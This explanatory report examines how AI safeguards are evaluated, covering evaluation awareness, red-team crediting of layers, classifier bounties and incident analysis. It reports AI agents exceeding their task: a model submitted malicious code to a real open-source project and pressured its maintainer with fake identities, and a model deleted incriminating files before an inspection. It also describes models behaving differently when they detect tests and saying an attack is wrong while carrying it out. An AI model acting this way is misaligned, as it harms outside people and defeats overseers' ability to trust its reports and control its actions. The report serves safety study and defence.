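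Human teams are too scarce for that, and a team that has found the fault once cannot look for it again with fresh eyes. *AuditBench* (2026) replaces them with an AI investigator that can be restarted as often as needed. It plants 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models, using two ways of planting each behaviour and two levels of training against discovery. The investigator questions a model over many turns and then names the behaviour it suspects. *AuditBench* varies the investigator's tools, from simple prompting to methods that read the model's internals, and compares success rates to measure each tool's marginal value. These values apply to an AI investigator, and a tool that it uses badly might still help a skilled person.

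### Removing a model's awareness of the test

Audits and behaviour tests give no protection if a model's good behaviour depends on evaluation awareness, meaning on detecting that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to mean much.

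One way to check is ablation. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and certain directions in those numbers correspond to ideas such as "this is fiction". One way to find such a direction is to give the model two nearly identical sentences, one saying it is being tested and the other saying it is having a conversation, and take the difference between its internal states. Ablation subtracts that direction while the model works, which weakens the idea. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the results of doing this with 14 directions, one at a time.

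| Test | How often the model mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a temptation to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Scenarios involving financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model had the chance, just before an inspection, to delete files that incriminated it. It normally refused, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed one of the directions. To check whether any disturbance of this strength would have the same effect, they also suppressed ten random directions on the 100 scenarios, and the model never misbehaved.

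Anthropic concluded that the good behaviour depended partly on the model's awareness of being tested, but most of it remained when that awareness was suppressed. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests with nothing suppressed. Suppression had a larger effect on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training, which in some cases then misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this to mean that the improvement during training was partly real and partly due to the model's growing ability to recognise tests. It added that recognising a test need not involve scheming, since it might simply remind the model of its principles.

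The 9% could be too high, because it is the highest of 14 results and the researchers chose the strength of the suppression to make effects as visible as possible. It could also be too low if the suppression was incomplete. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker when it takes a situation for a test, which makes its awareness directly observable. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, but interfering with the model's internal numbers reduced it less. If the same holds for Claude, some awareness remained when Anthropic measured its behaviour.

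A harder objection is that the researchers may have removed more than awareness. If the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with the one for "I should refuse", subtracting it weakens both, and the model misbehaves for a reason unrelated to tests. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the sentences it used to find some of the directions do not mention good or bad conduct. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) later strengthened the objection by reporting that some neurons affect both refusal and whether the model mentions being tested. A further adjustment restored some of the lost refusals while the model still seldom mentioned being tested, so at least part of the loss was probably a side effect. That work concerns refusals, and nobody has shown that the same overlap explains the deleted files.

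Adding awareness of being tested can give a different answer from removing it, as with refusal training and the classifier. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both on the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron. Suppressing awareness hardly changed how often the model favoured its own survival, while strengthening it cut that rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression probably had little effect because there was almost no awareness to remove. The unmodified model used words suggesting awareness in only 0.8% of its answers. The removal test shows that awareness was not distorting this model's results, but the addition test suggests that it could distort results for the model's successors if they get better at recognising tests.

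Something similar may have happened between two versions of one commercial model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of both versions on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. If Fable 5.2 recognised an evaluation using this task, the result would understate its cheating about fivefold. The test covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

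Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* cites Google DeepMind researchers who found in 2026 that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle or a contest, because it treated the unethical act as the solution. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. It complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning described them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it described them as tests of its limits. A company that reports halving test awareness may therefore have removed mostly the kind that makes a model look safer, or mostly the kind that makes it look worse.

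Anthropic has repeated the suppression test on later models. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppression made Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, cooperate more with users' harmful requests but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In June, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

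By November the published evidence had become harder to use. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score how clearly the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The link was clear in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The 43% figure is therefore consistent with a large hidden problem or with none. The 2025 card was more informative here because it reported how often the model misbehaved with and without the awareness.

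### From the test model to the real one

Retraining a model without one measure usually changes other things too. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their filtered and unfiltered models to read the same amount of text, so they had the filtered models read some of the remaining documents twice. The two groups therefore differ in the repeated text as well as the removed text. The researchers respond that scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so filtering is unlikely to have worked by making the models worse at everything. They accept that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests do not detect, and they expect more accurate filters to remove less.

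Measures outside the model avoid this problem because a developer can switch them off without retraining it. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Running identical attacks on both would isolate the effect of Fable's stricter safeguards. Comparing how real customers misuse the two would isolate it only if the same kinds of people used both.

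The tested models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered version could answer half of the dangerous-biology questions, and did not train them to hold conversations. A larger model might work out what the filter had removed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge when a model connects pieces of information that are harmless separately, and more capable models should be better at this. O'Brien and colleagues respond that earlier open studies of filtering used models of under 2 billion parameters, and they call for tests at several sizes to see whether the protection weakens as models grow. Until somebody runs those tests, a company with a far larger model has good reason to try filtering but no figure for its effectiveness to put in a fault tree.

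Auditing experiments are also limited because researchers plant the faults deliberately. A fault that arises by accident may be subtler, or may affect behaviour in ways nobody thinks to look for. *AuditBench* partly addresses this by planting behaviours in two ways, since a tool that works on both is less likely to be detecting traces of the planting. Natural faults would make a better test, but researchers cannot count how many an auditor missed unless they already know which faults are there.

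Anthropic seems to discount such evidence accordingly. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe and widespread hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier Claude models, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with training processes that staff deliberately designed to produce bad models. The report also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If it is, the alignment tests that Anthropic also relies on are weaker evidence than they appear, and its experience with earlier models may be too, because much of that experience came from similar tests.

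## Crediting each layer in a red-team exercise

After a red-team exercise, the developer can count how many attempts each layer stopped. That count is easy to misread because the layers act one after another. The first layer to block an attempt gets the credit, and the attempt never reaches the later layers.

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts on a copy of the imaginary service. The testers already have accounts, so the exercise doesn't test vetting. Refusal training stops 700 attempts, the classifier stops 290 of the remaining 300, and the account monitoring stops 6 of the last 10, so 4 get through. By number of attempts stopped, refusal training looks like the main defence and the monitoring looks almost useless.

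The credit each layer gets depends on the order in which the layers act. If the classifier acted first, it would stop 980 attempts and refusal training would stop only 10, but the same four would still get through.

To find out what each layer contributes, the developer can test the layers separately, run them all in shadow mode, or repeat the attacks with one layer removed.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, every layer examines every attempt and records its verdict, but none blocks anything. Here are the results for the same 1,000 attempts.

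| Layer | Blocks in sequence | Would block alone | Attempts that get through without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 700 | 700 | 8 |
| Classifier | 290 | 980 | 120 |
| Account monitoring | 6 | 600 | 10 |

The last column, taken from the same records, counts the attempts that the other two layers both missed. Each count includes the 4 attempts that get past all three layers, so removing refusal training lets in 4 more, removing the monitoring lets in 6 more, and removing the classifier lets in 116 more. Refusal training therefore matters least while the other two layers are working, even though it blocks the most attempts. During a classifier outage, it would stop 280 attempts that the monitoring misses.

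The records also show how often both layers miss the same attempt. Refusal training misses 300 attempts and the classifier misses 20. If they failed independently, 6 attempts would get past both, but 10 do. In the earlier example, the same overlap raised the service's yearly risk by about 60%.

Separate tests cannot show this. They would give miss rates of 30%, 2% and 40%, which multiply to 2.4 break-ins per 1,000 attempts instead of the true 4. The same error was large in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of six safeguards. The separate results suggested that 47% of attacks would get past all six, but 57% did. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so adding the other five gave less than half of the expected improvement.

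Separate tests also understated how often the combined safeguards would refuse legitimate users. When Alotaibi and Ahmed added a seventh safeguard, the separate results suggested that the full set would refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused when tested alone. Five of the seven safeguards had made no measurable difference to the main attack.

Shadow mode is hard to apply to refusal training, which is part of the model. When the model refuses, it writes no dangerous answer for the classifier to examine. The developer can get one from a copy of the model without refusal training, but the copy may word its answers differently. Shadow mode also affects account monitoring, which looks for patterns such as repeated retries. Testers have little reason to retry if no layer blocks anything, so the monitoring may catch fewer of them than it would in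 real use.

A developer cannot let every attack through on a live service, but it can run a new layer in shadow mode while the existing ones keep blocking. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newest classifier system this way on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. This kind of trial measures how often a classifier would refuse customers' requests, but it reveals little about how well the classifier catches attacks, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

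### What happens to a removed layer's traffic

A developer who removes a layer has to decide what happens to the requests it would have judged. The figure of 120 break-ins without the classifier applies if the service lets those requests through. If the service instead held back every answer until the classifier approved it, switching the classifier off would stop all traffic. No attack would succeed, and the service would appear safer without a classifier.

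Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured this effect on a gateway their research group had built to screen what passes between AI agents and outside tools. The gateway sends borderline cases to a classifier, which received 7,453 of the 25,000 test inputs. They switched the classifier off in different ways and counted how many of the gateway's decisions changed.

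| Treatment of borderline cases with the classifier off | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Allow them unless a later check objects | 674 |
| Leave them unresolved, so that a final rule blocks most of them | 135 |
| Treat them all as malicious, as the gateway does when its classifier fails | 12 |

The classifier's apparent contribution therefore varied 56-fold depending on what "off" meant. To isolate the effect of its judgement, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş left it in place but replaced its answers with a single fixed answer. When that answer was "harmless", 140 more attacks got through. When it was "malicious", 12 fewer got through, and the gateway blocked no additional legitimate requests.

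Because of the gateway's other rules, the classifier's answers could affect only 152 inputs, all of them attacks. Even a perfect classifier could do no better on those inputs than one that always answered "malicious", and a much stronger classifier changed the results very little. A developer who saw only the figure of 674 might have spent a lot of money on improving the classifier.

This problem is hard to spot in published results. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences against the same kind of attack. For 16 of them, the developers had measured the parts' contributions by removing or isolating them, but only one team clearly stated what happened to the traffic a removed part would have handled.

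### Why old attacks mislead

The table of 1,000 attempts comes from a fixed set of attacks, which limits the effect of luck, but real attackers adapt to the defences. The 10 attempts that get through without account monitoring come from testers who expected somebody to be watching. If they knew that nobody was, they could try for longer and take fewer precautions. If 40 in 1,000 new attempts then got through, the monitoring would be preventing 36 break-ins, rather than the 6 estimated from the fixed set.

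A classifier's measured effectiveness also depends on where the attacks came from. People who attack an unprotected model have no reason to evade a classifier, so almost any classifier looks good against their attacks. Attacks that got past last year's classifier make that classifier look bad, and they may make its replacement look better than it is if the developer trained it on them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much the choice of attack can affect results. At the same setting, one of their filters blocked all 100 attacks of one automated kind and none of 100 attacks of another kind. Their strongest safeguard let 3% of attacks succeed against one automated attacker, but 19% against another with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

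A removal test therefore needs new attempts by testers who know which layers are running and have time to look for a way past them. But with new attempts, the results again depend partly on luck. If 4 of 1,000 attempts succeed with refusal training and 8 of another 1,000 succeed without it, a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in five. By the formula used earlier for account monitoring, a reliable comparison needs about 5,800 attempts in each setting. If every attempt were a serious 30-hour campaign, each setting would keep about a hundred people busy for a year.

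The classifier would need far fewer attempts to test, about 65 in each setting, because removing it raises break-ins from 4 to 120 in 1,000. Layers that look dispensable need the most testing before anyone can safely drop them. A developer could use shadow mode and automated attacks to find those layers, then reserve its human testers for them.

### Recording effort, skill and access

A break-in rate means little unless readers know how skilled the attackers were, because an average over skilled and unskilled attackers could be badly wrong for either group. The 1,000 attempts fit the earlier example in which one attacker in five is skilled. Skilled attackers would then account for about 8 of the 10 attempts that get past both refusal training and the classifier. A red team made up entirely of skilled attackers would get 42 in 1,000 attempts past both layers, while a team with no skilled attackers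 would get 2.

Cunningham and colleagues recorded effort in several ways. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, which paid up to $35,000 for a successful attack, reported how long each attack took to develop. The company also counted queries and, for its newest system, estimated working hours from its logs. It excluded queries from participants who were refused 5% of the time or less, since they might have been using the free access for something else. That rule could also exclude queries from an attacker skilled enough to be refused that rarely.

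Testers' access determines which layers a test covers. For instance, if a company promises not to close testers' accounts, the exercise does not test account monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, such as higher request limits or even the model's weights. This produces cautious estimates, but the developer has to vet the testers more carefully because the access is dangerous.

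A red-team exercise also needs to record how serious each break-in is. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for attacks that get past safeguards against hacking. It combines four scores: how far the attack takes someone beyond what existing tools allow, how many dangerous tasks it works on, how easily someone who knows the method can use it, and how easily others could find the method. The scale separates hacking expertise from expertise with language models. Once a method is public, any hacker may be able to use it, even if only a specialist in language models could have discovered it.

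### Guidance on safeguard evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum says developers use their own staff, specialist firms, selected researchers and members of the public who compete for bounties as testers. Staff know the system best but may share its designers' blind spots. The Forum also describes attempts to estimate the remaining risk from the results, like the comparison of attackers' time in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

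The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what assumptions this involves.
2. List the safeguards. They may limit what users can get from the system, control who can use it, or keep the other protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting some of it or reviewing it.
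4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The first step would prevent some confusion about what a test measures. If the imaginary service were required to "block dangerous requests", refusal training would look essential because it blocks 700 of them. A requirement that no more than 5 in 1,000 serious attempts succeed would direct attention to what happens when each layer is missing. The service would narrowly fail that requirement if either refusal training or the monitoring were removed, and would fail it by a wide margin if the classifier were removed.

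The Institute accepts red-team results for individual safeguards or for all of them combined. Either can help show that a system is safe enough to release. But a developer could complete all five steps without removing a layer, and would still not know which layers are unnecessary.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. This is close to a removal test, because it compares a model with only its built-in safety training to one that also has classifiers. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

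Cunningham and colleagues then compared four safeguard designs by offering bounties to people who could get past them. Participants had to obtain answers to eight dangerous questions. A break-in counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Detail matters because getting past the safeguards can make the model less capable. A model's score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 49% under one method of attack and to 32% under another.

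| Design | Queries by attackers | High-risk break-ins | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which judges questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
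| Probe first, then a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly needs less computing, about a fortieth as much as the second. The gain in security is less certain. One break-in in 198,000 queries is a much lower rate than 13 in 695,000, but if the two designs were equally strong, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The evidence is better for the three newer designs together. They had 8 break-ins in 993,000 queries, and if they were no stronger than the design with 13 in 695,000, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

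Before testing the third design, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave participants old questions with their marking schemes. The designs protected different models, which makes it harder to separate the classifiers' effect from that of the models' own refusals. Drawing on earlier Anthropic research, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the whole system's security depends mostly on the classifiers.

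Break-in rates must also be read alongside refusal rates, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass any red-team exercise. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. It is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates. At 0.05%, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, nearly all presumably harmless.

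### What a failure to break in shows

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal break-in (one that works on all eight questions) for the third design in the table. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result fairly reflected its participants' abilities but was a poor guide to what better-equipped attackers could do.

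Even if testers find no break-in, equally skilled attackers may still find one. SecurityWeek reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that more than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bounty programme had produced no universal break-in. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one break-in every 333 hours. At that rate, ten equally skilled attackers could expect to find one within a working week.

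Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this break-in was narrow, and much weaker models could find the same software flaws. It therefore did not contradict the bounty result, which concerned universal break-ins, but it shows that outsiders can get past a system's safeguards within days even when "no universal break-in" is true of it.

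Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this method, and an attacker would now look for another. US government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and judged both versions extremely strong. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier broad enough to send almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a narrower classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but the announcement does not give the rates at which attackers got past each version. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether diverting the extra questions had prevented any attacks or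 had only inconvenienced users.

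## Learning from incidents and near misses

Unlike a red-team exercise, a real incident tests whichever safety measures happen to be working, with attackers and timing the developer did not choose. Some incidents are precursors, which remove part of the protection against a disaster without causing one. Precursors are much more common than disasters, so a developer can learn from them sooner.

On the imaginary AI service, half of the ten misuse attempts a year get past vetting and 30% of those get past refusal training, so about 1.5 a year reach the classifier. After ten years, the developer would have about 15 such attempts to study and probably no disasters. Suppose the classifier missed three of the 15, but account monitoring caught them. If the classifier's true miss rate were only 2%, that many misses would happen by chance about three times in 1,000, so the developer could be fairly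 sure that the 2% estimate was too low.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has studied near misses systematically since 1979, after a committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study had urged it to make more use of operating data. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme began shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and its first major report, in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979.

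Analysts start with a risk model of the nuclear plant. They mark everything that failed in the incident as failed and give everything else its usual chance of failing, even if it worked during the incident. They then use the model to calculate the chance that the same failures would lead to core damage if they happened again.

Suppose an attacker on the imaginary service gets past vetting and refusal training, and the classifier stops the attempt. Vetting and refusal training then have a failure chance of 1. The classifier's failure chance is still 0.02 and the monitoring's is still 0.4, so the score is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. If the attacker had also beaten the classifier and only the monitoring had stopped the attempt, the score would be 0.4. Neither attempt does any harm, but the second comes fifty times closer to disaster by this measure.

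If no incident has yet tested a fault, analysts score it by how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If the imaginary classifier were off for a month, the service could expect 10/12 of an attempt, and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6% of attempts would get through. The chance of disaster that month would be about 0.05 instead of 0.001, so the outage would score 0.049 even if no attacker had noticed it. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on its contractors' traffic was a fault of this kind.

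The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for a precursor at a score of one in a million. A score of one in 1,000 makes an event a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. When an event starts with a disturbance such as an emergency shutdown, the threshold may be higher, so that routine shutdowns do not count.

One significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid had cracked, and the lid itself had deteriorated. The NRC also counted two faults that came to light on different dates. Debris might have clogged the sump that supplies emergency cooling water, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating that water. The plant would have needed the sump and the pumps if a nozzle had broken and let cooling water escape. No accident happened, but the NRC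 scored the combination at 6 in 1,000.

Scoring each fault separately could have hidden much of that danger, just as removing one measure at a time from the imaginary service understated the effect of removing three together. The NRC therefore looks for faults that overlapped in time, and includes equipment that staff had taken out of service for tests or repairs.

Its analysts can still miss overlaps. Plants don't usually file a report when one of several parallel sets of equipment fails, and analysts search a plant's other reports no more than a year back. They also don't redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals another fault from the same period.

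The NRC uses precursors as a partial check on the accidents that its risk models predict. An AI developer could use near misses to check its fault tree in the same way. If most of them followed a route that was not in the tree, the developer would need to add a branch for it, regardless of the total probability calculated from the tree.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well advanced models can hack. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities.

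In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

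| Measure | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' cyber classifiers | Absent | UK AISI had switched them off |
| Limits on internet access | Absent | Agents needed to download tools, and UK AISI did not expect them to target outsiders |
| Monitoring built to watch the test live | Absent | Nothing could block an action as it happened |
| Instruction not to deceive people or misuse the internet | Absent | UK AISI had not thought it clearly necessary for models with safety training |
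| The models' own training | Failed | Agents acted against outsiders in 10 runs |
| Checks on the task | Failed | Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed |
| General security monitoring | Worked late | The actions began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July; staff then stopped every run within an hour |
| Human review | Held | The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened suspicious code only in an isolated environment |
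| Sandbox around UK AISI's other systems | Held, but unchallenged | No agent tried to break out |
| Checks by users of the open-source project | Never tested | The malicious code never reached them |

The sandbox deserves less credit than the human reviewer. It kept the agents away from UK AISI's other systems, but nobody knows whether it would have stopped an agent that tried to reach them. The errors in the prompts don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

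UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Limits on access may well have made no difference while models were too weak to attack anyone. Once models could, safety depended on those limits, but the earlier decision to do without them still stood.

We can try to score the incident as the NRC would. The classifiers count as failed, even though UK AISI switched them off on purpose. That left human review as the main safeguard between the malicious code and the project's users. The chance of the code getting in was therefore the rate at which maintainers in that position would accept such code. That rate might be 10% or 1%, but nobody has measured it. A full score would also need estimates for several further steps, because malicious code in one project would usually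 fall far short of a catastrophe.

For now, the exercise is more useful for listing which safeguards remained than for producing a numerical estimate. UK AISI similarly noted that its safety margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Replaying the incidents

AI researchers can come close to rerunning an incident with one fault repaired, which nobody can do for a nuclear near miss like Davis-Besse. They return the model to the moment before it acted, change one thing and let it continue with a simulated internet.

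In October 2026, UK AISI's researchers did so in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). On long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading wording, such as references to real people as "personas". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

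Anthropic published its own investigation of the UK incident on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. In September, Anthropic had also replayed a separate incident from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library. The people who set up that test had mistakenly left internet access open.

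| Replay of Mythos 5 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK incident | 16 statements that the people and the internet were real | Attack continued in all 25 replays |
| UK incident | The same, plus a section forbidding the attack | Attack continued in 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic's incident | Added signs that the system was real | No clear change: about 45% went ahead either way |
| Anthropic's incident | One line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | None went ahead by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
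| Anthropic's incident | Reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | 90% stopped |
| Anthropic's incident | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% stopped |

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real therefore made no difference in the UK replays, but a blunt statement did in Anthropic's. Timing may be part of the reason. Anthropic found that a reminder quickly became less effective as the model carried on with its own plan, and the UK statements were in a summary that the model read before up to 50 more turns. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the ban was in the same summary and usually worked. A ban is a direct instruction to stop, whereas the model has to infer from a fact about the target that it should stop.

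This evidence suggests that a clear ban is valuable and easy to add, although 3 failures in 25 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 31%. The test may also understate the ban's value, since developers would normally put such a rule in the model's instructions, not in a summary.

Asking the model about its conduct would have been much less informative. With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in five of the six other models they compared. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. A developer who tested safety training by interviewing the model could therefore wrongly conclude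 that the training had worked.

### Why newer models behaved better

The UK researchers then built 100 simulated hacking tasks that tempted models to attack an outsider, and ran eight models on them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
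| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros in the table are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test ended. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

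Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to training, but the UK researchers say they can't confidently separate the effects of better training from those of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

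Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. The company took a copy of the model from partway through training and trained it further on a wider set of exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for giving up when a task has no legitimate solution. It then scored how far the model twisted evidence to justify carrying on, from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was 5.2 before the additional exercises, 2.8 after them, and 4.1 for the released version of Mythos 5.

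Anthropic had removed a few early exercises of this kind from the released model's training. It had trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now regards the removal as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

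The exercises may have looked unnecessary because the tests left out the situation in which they mattered. Anthropic had never tried a hacking task that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The comparison was also flawed because the version without the exercises had another change in its rewards.

This makes it likely that training can help, but it does not settle the dispute. The experiment measured biased reasoning in simulations, and Anthropic did not report whether the additional exercises also made the model better at recognising simulations. The UK evidence shows that newer models notice tests more and attack less, but not that they attack less because they notice the tests. Replaying the incidents while suppressing the models' awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did in other tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, would address the question more directly.

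The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tasks, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement of about two and a half times, whereas going by the UK figures it was 60 times or more. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and used an AI tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both sets of tests, but neither set gives a failure rate that an analyst could safely put in a fault tree.

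### Trying absent measures on old incidents

Researchers can also test safety measures on the record of an incident that happened without them in place. Anthropic did this with three incidents from its own tests, which involved Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
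| Checker that approves each action in Anthropic's coding tool | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Monitor that reads the record afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% |

The classifiers look best, but they would have blocked the tests themselves, because they reacted to the opening instructions, which asked the model to hack something. Evaluators who want to measure hacking ability have to switch the classifiers off and therefore need other protection, such as a properly closed network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

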